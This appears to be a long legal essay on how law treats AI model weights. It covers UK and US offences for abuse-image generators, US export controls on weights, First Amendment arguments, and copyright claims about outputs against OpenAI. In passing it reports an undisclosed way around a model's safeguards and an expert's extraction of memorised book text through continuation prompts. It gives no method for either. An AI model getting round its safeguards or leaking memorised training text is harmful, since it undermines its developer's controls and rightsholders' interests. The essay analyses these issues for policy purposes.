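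EU law has mostly dealt with images rather than models. A 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise child abuse images, including realistic pictures of children who don't exist. Member states may exempt someone who makes such pictures purely for private use, as long as there is no risk of the pictures spreading and they were made without pornographic material showing real children or real people who look like children. The last condition could matter a great deal for AI, because a generator's training data may have included such material. It is an open question whether training on a photograph counts as using it to produce a later picture, similar to the question about derivative works.

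In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to replace the directive with one that also criminalises AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. The word "primarily" would make the test narrower than the British one. The IWF, a British charity that finds abuse images online, was still urging the EU to act in 2026, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. The 2026 negotiations on amending the EU AI Act also covered a ban on systems that generate abuse images or digitally undress people. But the AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers selling, deploying and using systems, and a ban of that type doesn't make it illegal merely to possess a model.

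### Why an American offence is harder to write

In the United States, it may not even be a crime to keep the images that Model D produces. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) contains the 25 August opinion of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make obscene pictures of children and sent some to a minor. They concede that no picture shows a real child.

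The Seventh Circuit upheld the trial court's dismissal of the charge of possessing the pictures at home. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects people who keep obscene films at home. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1990 for images of real children, reasoning that a market for them leads to more abuse, but in 2002 it refused to extend that reasoning to "virtual" images. The government told the Seventh Circuit that offenders use such pictures to groom children, and that police now waste time searching for victims who don't exist. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected the same arguments. They had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to today's technology, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

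Charges of producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to a minor are still pending. So an American may have a right to keep a picture at home even if making it was a crime.

None of the charges was for having Stable Diffusion. The government intended to mention the download at trial only to show a link with interstate commerce, which federal law requires. If Congress made it a crime to keep a generator like Model D at home, defendants would argue that the government can't ban keeping the tool if it can't ban keeping the images it produces. Prosecutors could answer that *Stanley* covers only watching films, and that a generator is equipment for making them. That answer is reasonable, but no appeals court has ruled on it. Whether weights are themselves protected speech is a separate dispute. An offence limited to models adapted to depict particular real children would be much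 safer from constitutional challenge, because the Court noted in its 2002 decision that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests.

Gullon-Scott (2026) writes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional protection applied in the US ruling has no real counterpart in the UK. British law also forbids possessing realistic computer-made abuse images, so a ban on the generator only extends that prohibition to the tool that makes them.

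Most American states now have laws against AI-generated abuse images, but these generally cover the images rather than the models. In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create such images. This is close to the British offence, except that the prosecution has to prove knowledge. It is unclear whether the law would survive a challenge based on *Anderegg*, which doesn't bind courts in Tennessee. For fake intimate images of adults, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publication and requires platforms to remove the images, but it doesn't ban possession of the tools used to make them.

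### Crowbars and DVD copiers

English burglary law has long used the words "made or adapted", but they matter less there. Under the Theft Act 1968, it is an offence for people to have with them, away from home, any article for use in a burglary or theft. The offence depends on what the holder intends to do. If the article was made or adapted for burglary, that is evidence of the holder's intention, which a defendant can answer with an innocent explanation. Under the new offence, what the article was made or adapted for is the main element of the crime. Unlike the Theft Act offence, the new one also applies at home.

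American law on breaking copy protection has dealt with the same problem in software. Section 1201 of the copyright title of the US Code prohibits making, importing or trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on films, games and other works. A tool is covered if it meets any of three tests: its maker designed it primarily to break locks, it has only limited commercial significance for anything else, or someone markets it for that use. An ordinary computer can also break locks, but it isn't covered because it meets none of these tests.

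The second test comes close to a capability test, because it depends on what a tool is useful for, not on what its maker intended. Applied to image generators, it would cover a model that does little except produce abuse images, even if nobody could show why it was made. Model D would probably fail all three tests. A general image generator would easily pass the second, and would pass the other two unless its developer designed or marketed it for abuse.

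| Law | Acts covered | What makes the thing unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| UK abuse-image generators (2026) | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Someone made or adapted it for that use |
| UK intimate-image generators (2026) | Making, adapting, supplying | The maker or supplier means it for that use |
| Tennessee (2025) | Producing, possessing, distributing | Its specific design |
| UK Theft Act (1968) | Carrying away from home | The holder means to use it for burglary or theft |
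| US section 1201 (1998) | Making, importing, trafficking | Main design purpose, lack of other uses, or marketing |

Section 1201 doesn't forbid possession, so people may keep a program for copying DVDs even though selling one is illegal. It also has exceptions for encryption research and security testing that let researchers develop some of the tools they need.

### When the training data contained abuse images

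In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 suspected abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion captioned web links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the images. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. The Stanford report also recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at about the time LAION published the cleaned dataset, and described the removal as a planned retirement.

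The British generator offence doesn't cover a general image generator whose developers didn't know there were abuse images in its training data, because they didn't make it to create such images. Neither British nor American law makes a model's weights illegal to possess simply because the training data included unlawful pictures. People who downloaded the pictures were at greater legal risk, though the usual possession offences have defences for those who didn't know what they had.

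The legal definition of an image creates a less obvious risk. The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 counts stored data as a photograph if it is "capable of conversion into a photograph", and US federal law has a similar rule. If a model memorized an indecent photograph of a child closely enough for someone to recover it, the model's weights might legally count as an indecent photograph too. The whole file would then be contraband, even if the developer never wanted the picture.

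This is unlikely for any particular picture, given how few training images researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion. But it is hard to rule out, because the normal way to check is to try to generate the picture, and a tester who succeeds has committed an offence. Authorised testing would help.

The definition is better read as covering a picture already in the data, not one that a model could make up. Cooper and Grimmelmann drew much the same line between memorizing a photograph and combining what a model has learned from many. Read literally, the definition might cover every capable image generator, since a user can "convert" its weights into an indecent picture by running it. Parliament can't have thought so, because it would then have had no need for a new offence.

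### Should possession be a crime?

The main argument for a possession offence is that it lets the police act when they find the generator, whether or not they find any pictures. A rule against outputs applies only once a picture exists, and by then it may have spread. Anyone with a generator at home can make as many pictures as they like without a company seeing the prompts, and can delete them before the police arrive. The public also loses very little from the ban, because a model adapted specifically for abuse images has no ordinary lawful use. This second point makes Model D an easy case, but it doesn't apply to a general model that is useful to millions of people, even if a few could use it to do harm.

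Critics of possession offences usually worry that they cover too many people. The British offence mostly avoids this because a model's mere capability is not enough, but the ignorance defence does not protect everyone who is unaware of what they possess. For example, an archivist might copy ten thousand adapted models from a public site, one of which is a prohibited generator. If it had a harmless name, the archivist would probably have a defence. If the name was suggestive, a court could find that the archivist had cause to suspect and convict, even if the archivist had never looked at the file. Requiring the prosecution to prove knowledge, as Tennessee does, would be fairer to people who handle models in bulk, but it would also let off some who deliberately avoided looking.

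Researchers face a greater risk. Someone who studies how these generators spread, or builds software to detect their output, may need to possess one. The defence for preventing crime should cover much of this work, but researchers would have to prove it after being charged, and a university's lawyers may not want to rely on that. Official authorisation is safer for those who get it, but it lets the government choose who may examine these models, which is awkward for a researcher who wants to criticise the government's scheme. An exception for good-faith research, like those in section 1201, would be better, with conditions on storage so that collectors can't use it as an excuse.

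Purpose can also be hard to prove, because nobody can read it from the weights. The best evidence will often be outside the file, in the maker's messages, the choice of training pictures or the description on a download page. Without such evidence, prosecutors have to rely on how the model behaves. Police experts could compare it with the base model, and if the adapted version produces abuse images far more readily, that suggests it was adapted for that purpose. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a model adapted for lawful pornography might show some of the same change. It is most persuasive when the adapted model has become worse at everything else.

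## Weights as goods under export control, and the free-speech objection

The British offence against abuse-image generators depends on someone having a bad purpose, and nobody involved with Model C had one. Its developer lawfully trained it as a general assistant, but it can give expert help with weapons. Export control can restrict such a model before anyone misuses it.

Exporters check their products against a government list of items that have both civilian and military uses. The entries describe what an item can do, or a technical feature that indicates that ability, such as the speed of a chip or the precision of a machine tool. If a product matches an entry, the exporter may need a licence, depending on the destination and the buyer. Officials deciding on a licence don't have to find anything wrong with how the product was made, or any plan by the buyer to misuse it. These rules make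 it an offence to export the product without a required licence, but not to keep it in the country.

### ECCN 4E091

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the American list of dual-use items and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau added model weights as ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the entry as the first export control on model weights.

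The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies controlling weights by predicting what other people could do with a model. A model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, might give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they need to make a weapon cheaply. The bureau chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and competitors may be able to reverse-engineer these with much less effort than it takes to train new weights.

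The export-control entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by relabelling the last part of training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the entry covered only closed-weight models.

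The bureau required a licence for every destination, including allied countries, because it thought sending weights anywhere abroad made theft more likely. When deciding whether to grant one, it would have considered the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security the recipient promised. It made exceptions for some low-risk destinations and approved recipients.

The rule also applied to weights produced outside the United States on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to King & Spalding, another law firm. Nearly all advanced chips are made this way. A French company that trained a closed model in France could therefore have needed an American licence, or an exception, to send the weights to Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security also publishes a list of warning signs for exporters, and its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* adds one for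 cloud companies about helping to train a model above the threshold for customers headquartered in certain foreign countries.

### Why the rule left out published weights

American export regulations generally don't apply to published technology or software, such as files posted on a website where anyone can download them and pass them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, because the best of them were less capable than the best closed models.

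As a result, a company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to one customer in Norway, but could have published them for the whole world without either. The usual justification for allowing publication is that export control exists to keep things from people who don't already have them, which is impossible once a file is on a public website. That explains why the bureau can't usefully restrict weights after publication, but it is a poor reason to let a developer publish dangerous weights in the first place.

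The exclusion is also a policy choice that the bureau could change. Since 2020 it has controlled certain files for making guns, even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine. Weights are similar because a short program can run them with little further work, but the bureau made no such exception for them.

### What 10²⁶ operations catches

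A common estimate for a language model is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts towards N.

| Training run | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
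|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Hypothetical distilled model | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |

Five days after the bureau published its rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total but took only about a thirtieth of the rule's computing threshold to train. The rule did not cover R1 because it was an open model, but it would not have covered a closed American model made in the same way either.

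Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is probably the most serious problem for a threshold like this. Suppose the large model in the table can help with weapons, and a developer uses it to write two trillion tokens of training text for a model with 70 billion parameters. The small model might learn most of what made the large one dangerous, with less than a hundredth of the operations in the threshold. The bureau could have argued that the operations used to write the text should count as well, but the developer would have had a good reply, that running the large model isn't training the small one.

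Training methods also improve. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about a ninth as many, 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. A new model could then match models the threshold originally covered while using far fewer operations. A fixed threshold can also cover models that can't help anyone make a weapon, such as a huge one trained only on weather records.

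Counting operations still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents to find out whether it needs a licence. The number is also hard to dispute for anyone with the training records. Someone who has only the weights can't work it out, though, because two files of the same size may have taken very different amounts of training. The bureau wanted to restrict models for what they can do, but its entry identified them by how much computation was used to train them.

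### What has governed weights since May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the bureau hadn't specifically addressed the control on weights. The press release couldn't itself repeal the rule, and a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect. A company that exported covered weights without a licence in that period was arguably breaking the law, even though the government had said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

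The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had never enforced the old rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the parts repealed and mentions no new entry for weights.

The new rule restricts chips and remote access to them. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about 39 days to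 perform 10²⁴, which is more operations than the distilled model in the table needs. So the new limit affects much smaller training runs than the old threshold did. But it only makes training harder for certain companies, and someone who already has a capable model can send the weights abroad without sending any chips.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models without using the list, by sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce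 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

The concern was apparently about hacking. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, but that the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. If that is right, the letter did little for security, since a foreign hacker could have used one of those models.

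On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that it ended the requirement for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the last letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required".

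The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown points out that if the department was treating the models as controlled technology, it didn't identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Fable's customers never receive its weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export, provided they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau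 didn't already have it.

One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Because the department has withdrawn the letter, a court may never decide whether it had that authority. The withdrawal does not prevent the department from sending a similar letter to another developer.

As of December 2026, American law has no general licence requirement for exporting weights. Exports of closed weights to embargoed countries, sanctioned buyers and weapons programmes are presumably still restricted, as they are for any unlisted American product. The regulations generally don't cover published weights.

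### China and the EU

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export. Since 2020 the catalogue has included personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which is why selling TikTok's algorithm abroad needs Beijing's approval. The July 2025 revision listed some AI techniques but not model weights as such, and it had no compute threshold. A year later, Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3 available online worldwide.

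The EU's dual-use regulation has a common list too. An update in November 2025 added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but not model weights. The regulation also exempts software and technology in the public domain, much as the American one does. Exporters may still need permission to send an unlisted item abroad if it is meant for a weapon of mass destruction, so a European developer couldn't freely supply a foreign nerve-agent programme with a closed model. (The EU AI Act has a compute threshold, but it triggers safety duties and doesn't restrict exports.)

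### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

A future American rule might cover published weights, for example by treating them like the gun files. Developers would then object that it violated the First Amendment, and their argument would go roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects publishing information, including computer code.
2. Model weights are information of this kind.
3. Requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which means that the government prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards.
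4. The danger from a capable model is not enough to justify a prior restraint.

The claim that code is speech comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review. It limited its ruling to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government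 relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion, though famous, is not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But it said courts must also consider what code can do when a computer runs it. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

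In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit held that even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program. The court reasoned that the law against tools for breaking copy protection targeted what DeCSS did to a DVD, not what it communicated to programmers. Such a law only has to pass "intermediate scrutiny", which means roughly that it must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

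The dispute over gun files looks like the closest match for weights, but it left the free-speech question unresolved. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol in 2013 and took them down when the State Department said it might need a licence. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the government's rules while the case continued. Two judges thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company, and didn't decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. The third thought the rules were probably an unlawful prior restraint. The government settled in 2018, before that court had given a final answer.

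### Source code or a device?

The reasoning of *Bernstein* and *Junger* doesn't fit weights very well. A programmer who publishes source code has chosen each line and expects other programmers to understand it. Weights are numbers that a training program set automatically, and nobody can learn much by looking at them. On this view, publishing weights is more like giving away a device than publishing source code.

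Supporters of the speech argument can reply that *Corley* protected object code, which hardly anyone reads either. Researchers also study published weights with special tools, and releasing a model is a normal way to share scientific results. The government itself classed weights as "technology", meaning information, although the same rule described AI models as software programs. That label probably matters little, because the bureau was deciding where to list weights, not interpreting the Constitution.

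The *Corley* court also observed that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, which helps the developers. Model A's weights hold a novel in a form that only a machine can read, so at least part of what they contain is expression. But that expression isn't the developer's own, nobody has a First Amendment right to publish a pirated novel, and most of a model isn't memorized text anyway.

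Whether people can read weights may matter less than both sides assume, because a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a licence requirement if it was aimed at what the weights do. This is harder to argue for Model C than it was for DeCSS, which unlocked a disc, because Model C is dangerous for the text it produces, which contains good advice about weapons. Restricting a model because of the information in its output looks like regulating content, which the government can usually defend only by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The developers' case is weaker for a model that can break into computers on its own, because the government is then worried about the break-in and not about anything a person might read.

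The government can sometimes pass the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, including advice on peaceful methods. But that ban covered help to particular groups, whereas a public download page is open to everyone, and most people who download a general-purpose model want it for ordinary work.

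Two rulings from 2025 bear on the free-speech objection, but neither settles it. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security, which would help the government defend a rule on weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a Florida federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If outputs weren't speech, it would be hard to see why weights should be. As late as October 2026, Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

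Vagle argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to block a film. By contrast, the 2018 export control law exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, and the *Bernstein* judges objected to a similar lack of review. The letter to Anthropic would have fared badly under the *Freedman* standard, since it took effect at once and gave no details. Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent and fair procedure set out in a statute.

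### Exporting Model C

Suppose Model C took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its developer, in California, keeps the weights closed. If ECCN 4E091 had been enforced, the developer would have needed a licence or an exception to put a copy on a server in Singapore. It can now do so without either, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers another rule. British customers who use the model through a website receive no weights, so on the bureau's traditional view the developer exports nothing to them. However, the department could still send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received at any time.

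A free-speech objection would be weak here. A company that copies a file to its own server abroad isn't telling anybody anything, and a licence requirement would leave it free to publish whatever it likes about the model.

If the developer decides to release the weights, neither the old rule nor the current ones require a licence. Suppose the department sends a letter the night before the release forbidding it. The developer would answer that the regulations don't cover published technology, and the department would reply that the weights aren't published yet. The constitutional objection would be strongest here, because officials would be stopping a publication in advance based on what readers might learn from it. A court might still uphold the letter if the department had tested Model C and could show it gives substantially more help with weapons than anything already available. Without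 such evidence, the developer should win if the court treats weights as speech at all.

If the letter arrives a day after the release, it is probably useless because, as Khawam observes, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Similarly, in 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published much the same information. A foreign developer might release a model as capable as Model C within months, and an American court would then have to ask what the restriction still achieved.

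## The case for looking only at outputs

People fear Model C mostly because it might write text for someone planning an attack. If the danger is in the output, the law could deal with the output and ignore the weights. Many developers and quite a few legal scholars favour a similar approach to copyright.

People who would regulate only outputs argue that a legal wrong requires an effect on somebody, and that weights have no effect until someone runs them. The same weights can produce a wedding speech or a phishing email, and whoever operates the system around them can block the phishing emails and still allow the speeches. On this view, the law should therefore apply to outputs and the people who cause them, not to the weights themselves.

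### Effects and uses

Under existing law, an act can be a legal wrong even if it has no effect. Someone who photocopies a whole novel and puts the copy in a drawer may have infringed copyright, even if the author never finds out. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. A supporter of the output theory can answer that the law *should* require an effect. That view is reasonable for photocopies, but few people would apply it to drunk drivers, because the harm they risk is too serious.

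Weights do nothing until someone runs them, but that alone doesn't make them legal, since a pirated DVD is illegal even before anyone plays it. The DVD is useful only for showing the film, though, while nearly everything people do with a general model has nothing to do with the novels it has memorized. The argument for looking only at outputs therefore depends heavily on the weights having many lawful uses. It works well for a general assistant but badly for Model D, the generator adapted to make child abuse images.

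It also fails for some simple models. Haviv and colleagues want courts to judge outputs, but they mention the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which handles a new item by comparing it with stored training examples. Its parameters are the training data, so a company that sold such a model trained on novels would be selling the novels.

### Recorders, file sharing and internet access

American copyright law already follows something like the output theory when a company supplies a technology that other people use to infringe. In *Sony v. Universal*, a video recorder case that AI companies often cite, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that recording a programme at home to watch later was fair use. The majority also borrowed a rule from patent law about "staple articles of commerce", which are ordinary goods that infringers also use. Someone who sells such an article isn't liable for its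 buyers' infringement if it is capable of substantial lawful uses.

Software for swapping files directly between computers also had lawful uses, but in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Court unanimously held that a distributor could be liable for encouraging people to infringe, which is called inducement. Grokster had done this by, for example, marketing its program to users of Napster, an earlier service known for free music.

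On 25 March 2026 the Court narrowed liability further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly downloaded pirated music. According to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 apparent violations. All nine justices voted to reverse the verdict. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a company contributes to someone else's infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe isn't enough.

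Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies responsible for what their users generate. Anderson argues that the *Sony* rule may protect model developers, but only if they have no ongoing relationship with users. The case for that condition looks much weaker now, since Cox won despite having an ongoing relationship with every subscriber.

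A company can still be "vicariously" liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. An appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat monthly fee.

These cases only partly support the output theory, because they don't protect a developer whose own weights count as a copy of a novel. Product design can matter too, since a company that adapted a model to recite current bestsellers would presumably be offering a service tailored to infringement, even if it never advertised this. But under *Cox* it would be liable for its customers' copying only after a customer had infringed, which is roughly when the law would apply under the output theory.

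### Output claims against OpenAI

Some authors have tried to apply the output theory far too broadly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, writers including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman argued that every output of OpenAI's models infringed their copyright because the models had learned from their books. A California federal court dismissed the claim in February 2024. Techdirt's *As Predicted, Judge Dismisses Nearly All Of Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon* quotes the court's reasoning. Because the writers hadn't alleged that ChatGPT's answers contained direct copies of their books, they had to show that the answers were substantially similar to the books, but they hadn't described any answers.

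The ruling must be right, because nobody would call ChatGPT's recipe for lentil soup an adaptation of Silverman's memoir. The plaintiffs had taken a claim about how the model was made and relabelled it as a claim about outputs.

A narrower claim has been more successful in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2025 he let a group of authors pursue a claim that particular ChatGPT outputs infringed their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels. One was a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, and Stein thought a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar to the book because it reproduced protected elements such as plot and characters. He did not decide whether such summaries are fair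 use.

The newspapers' claim that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement has failed. Stein had let it proceed in April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) notes that the *New York Times* had supplied more than 100 pages of example outputs. After *Cox*, the *Times* dropped the claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the music publisher Concord had already dropped its similar claims against Anthropic. In August 2026, Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims for good.

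Both sides have now asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) and the other plaintiffs want him to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating books and copying them for training, neither of which depends on any output. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In one of them, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), a law professor who supports neither side, argues that courts should decide whether a use is transformative, an important part of fair use, by looking at outputs under realistic conditions. Records of ordinary ChatGPT conversations come close to that. For a model that anyone can download, realistic conditions would have to include people running it without a filter.

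### How well do the controls work?

The lawsuit has also produced some of the best evidence on whether a developer can block unlawful outputs. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company removes duplicate passages from the training data, uses training methods that discourage memorization, and teaches its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also checks outputs with a "Bloom filter", a compact list that a program can search very quickly, though with occasional false alarms.

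OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations, containing 95 million outputs, for text from the 212 books in the authors' case. The search found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages, and all but two were 32 words or shorter. The authors' side searched 108 million conversations and found 31 such passages.

Those rates are very low, though at OpenAI's figure a billion conversations would still contain about 700 such passages. More importantly, the search counted only text that nearly matched the books. It would not have counted the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, and a filter that looks for matching words won't catch it, yet Stein thought a jury might find that sort of output infringing.

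The authors' expert also tried to extract text from the models, mostly by giving them passages from the books and asking them to continue. After 5.3 million prompts, the longest continuous extract was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book, but it is several pages, which is hard to explain unless the weights had retained them. Researchers have extracted much more from some other commercial systems, so the controls against extraction evidently vary between systems.

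The Bloom filter helps both sides. It supports the claim that a developer can stop memorized text from reaching users. But OpenAI filled it with sequences that its own tests had found the models more likely to reproduce, which shows that OpenAI expected the text to be in the weights.

### Judging the output instead of the weights

Haviv and colleagues propose that researchers and courts judge copyright risk by a model's outputs and stop treating memorization as a stand-in for infringement. They argue that tests for memorization give both false positives and false negatives for infringement.

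Copyright doesn't protect everything a model memorizes. A model may reproduce the plain mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts, for example, without infringing anyone's copyright. Other outputs may infringe even though the model memorized no particular item. An image generator can draw Super Mario in a pose that appears in none of its training pictures, and the result may still infringe because copyright protects the character.

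How similar an output must be to infringe depends on the work. Copyright in a news report is "thin" because most of the report is facts, so generally only near-exact copying infringes. A novel has "thick" protection that covers its characters and story structure, so a paraphrase can infringe. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to build tests that reflect this difference and to treat the results as warnings to the developer, leaving courts to decide whether an output infringes.

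This is a good way to judge outputs, and it covers cases that an artifact theory would miss. The newspapers suing OpenAI also object to answers based on articles that the system, like Gemini, fetches when needed, whether or not the weights contain them. But the proposal doesn't show that a copy in the weights is lawful, since a developer might infringe once by storing a novel and again by showing it to a user.

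An output rule is also hard to enforce when only the user sees the outputs. The authors could search ChatGPT's conversations only because OpenAI had kept them and had to hand them over in the lawsuit. There is no such record for a model that someone runs at home.

### Who causes an output?

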